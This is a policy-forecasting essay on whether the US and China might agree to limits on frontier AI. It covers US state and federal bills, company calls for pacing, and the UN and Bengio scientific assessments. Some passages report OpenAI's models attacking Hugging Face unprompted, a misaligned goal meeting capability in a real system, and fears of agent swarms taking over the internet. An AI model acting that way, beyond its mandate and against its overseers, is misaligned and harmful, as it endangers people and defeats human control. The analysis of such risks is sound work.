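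Suppose the United States and China are discussing what share of their largest data centres to open to each other's inspectors. China's leaders would accept any share up to 45%. A treaty needs 67 senators, and the 67th most willing one insists on at least 50%, for fear of cheating, but no more than 70%, for fear of spying, so no share is acceptable to both sides. Ordinary legislation would need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 senators to end debate. If the 60th most willing senator would accept anything from 40% to 75%, a deal between 40% and 45% becomes possible.

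A domestic audit law might raise the senators' upper limits, because American companies would already have procedures for admitting outsiders. That wouldn't help here, because the obstacle is China's upper limit of 45%. A domestic law makes an agreement more likely only to the extent that American reluctance is the obstacle.

Putnam added that a leader with a small win-set, meaning that few deals would win approval at home, can use it to bargain. Trump, for example, could tell Xi that the Senate would reject anything below 50%. But a small win-set can also leave a leader unable to deliver what he signed, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol after the Byrd–Hagel resolution.

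Passing a law too early could also waste bargaining power. If Congress capped American training runs unconditionally, China would get much of what it might want from a deal without giving anything up. Congress could avoid this by writing a cap that takes effect only when China adopts the same one.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has not.

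| Law | In force from | Who has the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
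| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California can fine companies up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in any state. Of the provisions in these state laws, this requirement is the most useful for a treaty because it would create outside auditors who know how to examine an AI company.

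The states have avoided stricter rules so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law. In 2024, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

Newsom's position has since changed considerably. On 18 November 2026 he recommended that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and have the power to order emergency shutdowns. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom leaves office in January, so he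 risks little by making these recommendations. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

A California cap would cover most of the leading American laboratories, which are based in the state. But the federal government couldn't safely rely on it to meet treaty commitments. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't order state officials to enforce a federal programme, and California could repeal its law at any time. The cap would be useful mainly as a test of whether a government can define and enforce one.

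### The federal fight over state laws

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override, or pre-empt, many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had already refused to help when the Senate voted 99–1 that July to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

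In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal AI rules in exchange for pre-emption of state laws. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, called it a true bipartisan compromise and said that everyone hated it for that reason. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought that a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

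The two then put the frontier AI provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in a House committee. Trahan issued a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service).

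### Could the FRONTIER Act carry out a treaty?

The July version applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the two upper tiers, which depend on a developer's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the framework.

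A "very large" developer, one that has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, so it should not pass a company that faithfully follows a poor framework, though an auditor could. Verifiers would report at least every six months and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and defying one could cost $10 million a day.

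Much of this would be useful for a treaty, because the US government would know who the developers were, have trained people working inside the largest ones, and be able to stop a model. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves three large gaps.

Officials could raise the act's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations by regulation but not lower it. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, so the act would not cover runs up to 100 times the treaty's limit.

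Emergency orders require a finding about a particular model's danger, so they couldn't enforce a fixed limit on a model that nobody had yet shown to be dangerous. The bill also restricts who may see companies' incident reports and makes no provision for foreign inspectors. Congress would have to amend the act after an agreement, though amending a working law should be easier than writing a new one.

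The bill's timing is another weakness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that pre-emption would begin at once and never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to set up (ARI). The bill's deadlines support part of this complaint. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August 2027. Even if the first verifier got a licence then, the largest companies would have until late August 2028 to hire one.

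### Rival federal proposals

Another bipartisan group wants federal rules that don't pre-empt stricter state laws. Its SAFE AI Act, so far only an outline, would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government targeted emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

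Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most ambitious proposal on 3 September as forthcoming legislation (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could spend 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which the FRONTIER Act would not do.

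The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it might forbid models that companies already sell or soon will. Its passage would be extremely strong evidence that an agreement was coming, but its announcement is very weak evidence because two legislators can propose a bill whatever its chances of passing.

One of Anthropic's two proposals, the June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for independent evaluation and for "surgical" federal pre-emption that left other AI issues to the states. Quartz (2026) reported that the June plan would cover models above $10^{25}$ operations from companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, and would let the government block or delay dangerous releases.

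Anthropic privately circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This court test would be even less useful than the FRONTIER Act for enforcing a fixed treaty limit, because the government would have to prove such a risk each time.

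### After the midterms

Hopes for a law in 2026 had faded before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people following the issue saw only one bill with a chance of passing before 2027, a Senate effort by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Republican majority leader John Thune. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone.

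Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, while the presidency stays Republican (Frontier, *After the 2026 Election, AI Enters the Age of Operating Accountability*, 2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's expiry shouldn't change the forecast. It would be more informative if its sponsors failed to reintroduce it by the spring.

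The new majority seems keener on regulation, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and favours light regulation himself, expects this to push Congress towards modest rules. More hearings are more likely than a new law. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more congressional oversight.

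Divided government may matter less for a treaty than for a statute. In 1988 a Senate with a Democratic majority approved Reagan's missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5. If Trump signed an AI agreement with Xi, many Republicans would follow him, and many Democrats would already want limits. The difficulty is getting Trump to sign one. The midterms don't change that, so they justify a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.1.

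### Chinese law

China's leaders depend less on new legislation. The party can direct companies without a statute, and the legislative committee that ratifies treaties is very unlikely to defy it. A Chinese AI law would therefore be weaker evidence of a coming agreement than an American law would.

China's planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). There is reason to wait for the text of a law, because the government put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025.

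China's rules also have a gap that matters for a treaty. The main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public but exempts models that a company develops and uses only internally, so a dangerous training run could fall outside it. Standards that covered training would fill this gap, so they are the part of the November promise to watch for.

### Which laws should move the forecast

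A useful test is whether a law would give the US government a power it would need under an agreement and doesn't have now. The probabilities below are rough judgements about what will become law by the end of 2027, and they start from the illustrative forecast of 5%.

| New law | Chance if an agreement is coming / if none is | Forecast if it happens / if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cap on training that takes effect if China adopts the same one | 8% / 0.5% | 46% / 4.6% |
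| Federal licensing or audit power, with authority to stop a model | 25% / 12% | 9.9% / 4.3% |
| California power to shut down models or cap self-improvement | 45% / 35% | 6.3% / 4.3% |
| Federal transparency duties only | 30% / 27% | 5.5% / 4.8% |
| Federal pre-emption with no federal safety standard | 2% / 6% | 1.7% / 5.2% |

The audit power has a ratio of only about 2 because Congress has many domestic reasons to create one. In a letter to the Senate, ARI and many other groups asked for mandatory standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and didn't mention China. Transparency duties are a weaker signpost still, since California already requires most of what a federal law would.

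If Congress pre-empted state AI laws without setting a federal standard, the forecast should fall. Pre-emption would remove the only American rules written for frontier AI, end the work of the officials learning to enforce them, and show that Congress was willing to leave the companies alone. The Senate's 99–1 vote against pre-emption suggests that this is unlikely, so the forecast should rise very little if it doesn't happen.

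A few clauses could make an ordinary audit bill much better evidence that an international agreement is likely. They might let regulators lower the computing threshold to match an agreement, share audit findings with a foreign inspectorate, or admit foreign inspectors to American data centres. These clauses would have little use in a purely domestic law, and companies would probably fight them. If the bills of early 2027 include any of them, a forecaster should raise the estimated chance of an agreement without waiting for Congress to vote.

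## AI companies' calls for international limits

Any American law limiting frontier AI would apply to a handful of companies, several of which asked for limits in 2026. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged the US government to seek an arrangement with China. Their requests were vague, and both governments dismissed them within days. So far the companies have given up little, and a forecaster can learn more from that than from their requests.

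### What they asked for

On 28 July, before the companies themselves spoke, staff of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI later, and didn't ask anyone to slow it now. About 1,337 people had signed by the time Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and signatory, published issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

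OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees risked little by signing. On the first day, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some people still saw a risk, since 267 of the 1,134 names in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of that day's list, were anonymous. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the text understated the danger with phrases such as "may need". That wording probably also explains why so many people signed.

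The warnings became blunter in September. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on 4 September asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, without waiting for governments. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Ma (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that many of his colleagues feared extinction and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

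Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
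2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The international step is the vaguest, and Amodei did not ask for a halt to training. Still, he had changed his mind. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that in January he had thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on.

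The day before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued to Fortune for a US-China deal that could fit on one page, and said it would win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize. The deal would set requirements for development, testing and alignment that developers must meet before going further. The two countries or an international body would check that neither side broke the rules or pulled far ahead in the technology. Asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would be enough, Altman said probably not.

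OpenAI made a more precise proposal in May 2023, when Altman and two colleagues called for an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The three also suggested that governments might cap the yearly growth in frontier capability. More than three years later, no such authority exists, and Altman's 2026 version leaves out the threshold.

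Given this history, another call for limits is routine and raises a 5% forecast only to about 5.9%. Some observers updated much more, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, who became substantially more optimistic after the July statement. The statement is good evidence that people inside the laboratories are worried, but it gives little information about what the US or Chinese government would sign.

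### The replies

On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports both reactions.

Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the crowd that nothing Amodei had said would stop America's progress. Nvidia had an interest in that message, since a cap on training would reduce demand for its chips. It also had a quarrel with Amodei, who wants the US government to block sales of advanced chips to China.

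That last demand helps explain the reception in China. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's essay self-serving and said it came just as Chinese models were closing the gap. An engineer at DeepSeek wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. Whatever its motives, a company that asks China to slow down while seeking to deny it chips is asking it to accept second place.

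Neither government was rejecting all forms of AI safety. The consultant Paul Triolo said Xi wanted a serious dialogue on frontier models, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security called that week for more domestic oversight of AI. Trump's post was one of several times he rejected outside control that month, so it doesn't justify cutting the forecast again.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

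American antitrust law treats a deal between rivals to hold back products much like a deal to raise prices. But plaintiffs need to show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Companies are also generally free to ask the government for rules that would restrict competition. It is therefore legally safer for Altman to call for a treaty than to agree with Amodei on a slower schedule. This legal risk is a good reason for sincere companies to wait for governments, though insincere companies can also use it as an excuse.

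Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The suit hardly matters for a forecast, because private citizens brought it. A federal waiver would matter more, particularly if it let companies agree to limit the pace of development as well as share safety research. If the chance of such a waiver by the end of 2027 is 25% when an agreement is coming and 10% otherwise, a waiver would raise a 5% forecast of an agreement to about 12%.

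### What the companies have given up

A company can sincerely want international limits and still keep building. Suppose two laboratories each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a race between them at 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would gain from a rule that required both to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry in similar terms.

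But a company that wanted no limits could also call for them publicly, expecting governments to ignore it. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signers he knows are sincere. He may well be right, but the statement doesn't bind its signers to anything.

**Outside inspection** is the best evidence so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei says that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. A company planning to cut corners has more to fear from such evaluators than a careful one does. Their methods could also be useful to treaty inspectors. However, the evidence is weaker because Anthropic volunteered for this and can presumably end it. It would be a better sign if a rival admitted the same evaluators and let them publish their findings, because each company would then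 know something about the other's conduct.

The government caused most of the delays in the summer of 2026. It caused the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) reported that officials also made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. According to thezvi, Altman has also said that OpenAI partly halted its work in order to fix alignment problems, but outsiders can't easily measure that.

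Anthropic's November measures are more voluntary. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in general releases.

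The 14-day wait would slow a company only slightly. If a company trains a new leading model every 90 days and all its research stops during the wait, each cycle takes 104 days and progress slows by about 13%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that over six generations the wait would give the world only 84 more days, and thinks Anthropic should simply stop.

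Amodei wants a law to impose a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. On the same assumptions, that would slow progress by 40% to 50%. The difference between the 14 days Anthropic will accept alone and the 90 days is a rough measure of how much more delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

The timing of the announcement is also somewhat suspicious. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) dates Anthropic's stock market debut to 19 November, 11 days before the announcement. Announcing a delay before the sale might have lowered the share price. According to a timeline in The Next Web, the company filed for that sale, called for the option of a coordinated slowdown and released Fable 5 within a nine-day period in June. But Anthropic now has public shareholders who can complain about lost revenue, so further delays should be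 somewhat harder to make and therefore better evidence than earlier ones.

**Promises to stop.** OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Anthropic promised in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one, partly because its rivals were not bound by anything similar. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot tell when that condition has been met, because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

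**Lobbying and political money.** OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000, while Meta spent more than $24 million. These reports list the bills a company discussed but not its position on them. When companies' private requests have become public, they haven't always matched the companies' public statements. In June 2023, a month after OpenAI proposed its international authority, Time magazine published documents showing that the company had pressed European officials to loosen parts of the EU's AI Act.

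Political donations show more clearly where donors stand. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. That is about 0.002% of the nearly $1 trillion Anthropic would soon be worth. Both groups have campaigned mainly on domestic rules, so their spending is only indirect evidence of where the donors stand on a treaty.

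### Where the others stand

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for violations, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Altman called the accord "much better than nothing", as Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*.

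| Company | Position on international limits | Signed the White House accord? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants coordination with China while keeping chip controls | Yes |
| OpenAI | Wants a US–China deal on standards, testing and oversight | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Senior staff signed the July statement; no company endorsement at the time | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | Its chief scientist signed; no company endorsement at the time | Yes |
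| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Musk backed Amodei's essay; xAI staff were conspicuously absent from the July statement | Yes |
| Microsoft | Some employees signed; company position unclear | No |
| Nvidia | Huang gave Trump's rejection of Amodei's call a public platform | Yes |
| DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories | No known endorsement of either call | No |

Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) is the source for the information about Microsoft's employees. Musk's support deserves little weight by itself, because he signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, then launched xAI that July.

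Chinese companies' views are the hardest to infer. The companies can't easily contradict their foreign ministry, so their silence is weak evidence of what their engineers think. But an endorsement of international limits would be informative, because a large Chinese company would be unlikely to publish one unless Beijing was at least willing to tolerate it.

### Do companies lead governments?

AI companies' calls for international limits might make an agreement more likely for two reasons. An industry that supports a rule is no longer trying to block it, and it can supply details that diplomats lack. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, has a specific length. Inspectors would have to check how a company used its own models during the wait, and embedded evaluators are already in a position to learn how to do that.

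In 2026, government action mostly came first. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start AI talks, two months before the employees' statement, and the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, before the company announced any delay of its own. American officials had hoped for a dedicated round of AI talks before Xi's September visit, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). They wanted a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. Despite the companies' appeals, they had to fit AI into a meeting about trade.

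The companies may have had more influence at home. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and he says it recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. But Trump accepted only what companies could carry out by themselves, leaving out the part that would have bound him.

Critics also question how the companies would use their influence. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing would create queues, handicap the United States against China and concentrate a powerful technology in a few hands. Fortune (2026) replied that many regulated industries stay competitive, citing San Francisco's restaurants. The comparison is weak because a restaurant spends far less to meet its rules than a new AI company would spend on a permanent team of evaluators. A company's interest in rules that burden new competitors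 could still make its support last longer, as DuPont's self-interest did, but it also gives Beijing a reason to distrust whatever the company proposes.

Anthropic and OpenAI were never the most likely to block a treaty. Trump, Xi or a group of 34 senators could block one, and Nvidia and Meta have more reason than Anthropic to lobby them to do so. Forecasters should therefore watch the companies that have not asked for limits. If Nvidia or Meta has a 15% chance of backing binding international limits on training by the end of 2027 when an agreement is coming, and a 3% chance when none is, its support would raise a 5% forecast of an agreement to 21%. For a leading Chinese laboratory, those chances might be 20% and 3%, and its support would raise the same 5% forecast to 26%.

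## International scientific assessments of AI risk

In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued a warning about AI. The panel consists of 40 scientists and other experts from 37 countries, including two Americans and two Chinese, so its warning is harder for governments to dismiss as self-interested than the same warning from an AI company. But scientists can agree about a danger for decades without governments accepting binding limits, so another expert warning should barely change the forecast. The forecast should change more if the US and Chinese governments endorse the findings.

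### How shared findings might lead to a treaty

The best-known theory of how scientists influence treaties comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In 1992 he described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. Officials who don't understand a technical problem turn to these experts for advice. If experts in different countries give the same answer, negotiators have fewer facts to dispute and a common vocabulary for discussing the remaining disagreements. Some experts also take government jobs, where they can change what a government thinks is in its interest.

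Haas's main example was pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria at first saw pollution controls as a threat to its development, much as China may see limits on AI. Algeria's position softened after marine scientists gained influence inside the government.

Suppose each country would lose 100 units in an AI disaster, and a treaty would halve the chance of one. If a government loses 3 units by accepting limits, the treaty is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 6%. If American officials put the chance at 10% and Chinese officials put it at 2%, only the Americans would sign. If a joint assessment persuaded both that the chance was 8%, both would sign.

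Agreement on the risk could also prevent the treaty. If the assessment persuaded both governments that the chance was 4%, neither would sign. And if China's loss from limits were 10 instead of 3, because they would lock it into second place, China would refuse unless the chance was above 20%, even if the scientists agreed. Haas's mechanism works only when governments disagree mainly about the facts.

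### The climate precedent

Climate change is the best test of the theory, because in 1988, before they negotiated, governments set up a permanent scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Reagan administration supported the IPCC partly because it distrusted independent scientists who were already calling for action, so even the creation of such a body is ambiguous evidence.

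The IPCC finished its first report in August 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992. The timing fits Haas's theory well, but the convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the scientists' growing confidence didn't lead the largest emitters to accept any. In 2001 the IPCC judged it at least 66% likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to 90%. In 2013 it put the probability that humans were the main cause at 95%, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Kyoto limited neither the United States nor China, and the Paris agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target.

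The ozone talks, by contrast, produced a treaty before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole. Strong scientific agreement therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for binding limits.

The climate case is more encouraging for a weaker agreement. The 1992 convention legally required its members, including the United States and China, to report their emissions. An AI treaty could start with a similar duty to report large training runs. Such duties may not last, though. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave both the convention and the IPCC.

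### Two assessments of AI

There are now two international scientific assessments of AI. The older one began at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Two shorter updates appeared that autumn. The first covered capabilities, and the *Second Key Update* (2025) covered safeguards and risk management. The current edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), was published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report.

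The UN General Assembly founded the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair leads a team of independent experts; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
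| Government approval of the text | None; the advisers give technical feedback only | None |
| United States | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against appointing the members |
| China | Nominated an adviser for 2026 | Voted for the members |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving; experts disagree about the future | Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems don't yet exist |
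| Biological risk | Several developers couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make weapons | AI lowers the expertise needed, but nobody knows how much this raises the risk of an attack |
| Cyber risk | An AI agent found 77% of the software flaws in one competition; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more | The best models reproduced known flaws in 83.1% of 1,507 tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier |

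Bengio's team describes disagreement openly in its reports, noting that some experts think loss of control is implausible, others think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. The UN panel instead negotiated a common text. Its co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)). No member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell who disagreed or by how much.

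The warnings became stronger after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that summer. In September the UN panel published a short brief on the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

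The two assessments are not independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's preliminary report cites his safety report several times. Critics have also questioned the panel's independence from the industry. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the panel has close links to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. A government that dislikes the findings could use the alleged links as an excuse to dismiss them, whether or not the links affected the findings.

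### What the votes reveal

The General Assembly created the UN's AI panel by consensus, which Denmark welcomed on behalf of the European Union (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). But in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

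The American vote is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. On the day the Assembly founded the panel, the United States cast the only vote against a routine text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Washington objects to the panel partly because it objects to the UN, and Trump could still accept the same scientific findings in a deal with Xi. The American refusal to back the 2026 safety report is a slightly worse sign for an agreement, because that report is not a UN project. Both decisions fit the hostility to global rules that Trump repeated all year, so they don't justify a separate cut to the forecast.

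China's support is also weak evidence. Its representative asked the panel to make "capacity-building" a core issue, meaning help for countries that lack AI expertise and equipment. Voting for the panel let China side with developing countries and isolate the United States without accepting any limit on Chinese laboratories. In July the state news agency Xinhua reported Bengio's warning that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). China's leaders evidently don't mind people hearing the warning, but that doesn't show they will act on it.

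The two Americans on the UN's AI panel, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are both academics (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so the signatures of the two American and two Chinese members do not commit their governments to anything.

### Agreement between Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small private meetings that began in 2023, have brought together prominent researchers such as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These included copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction,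 and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. Later that year, in Venice, the participants called for international bodies to prepare for AI emergencies.

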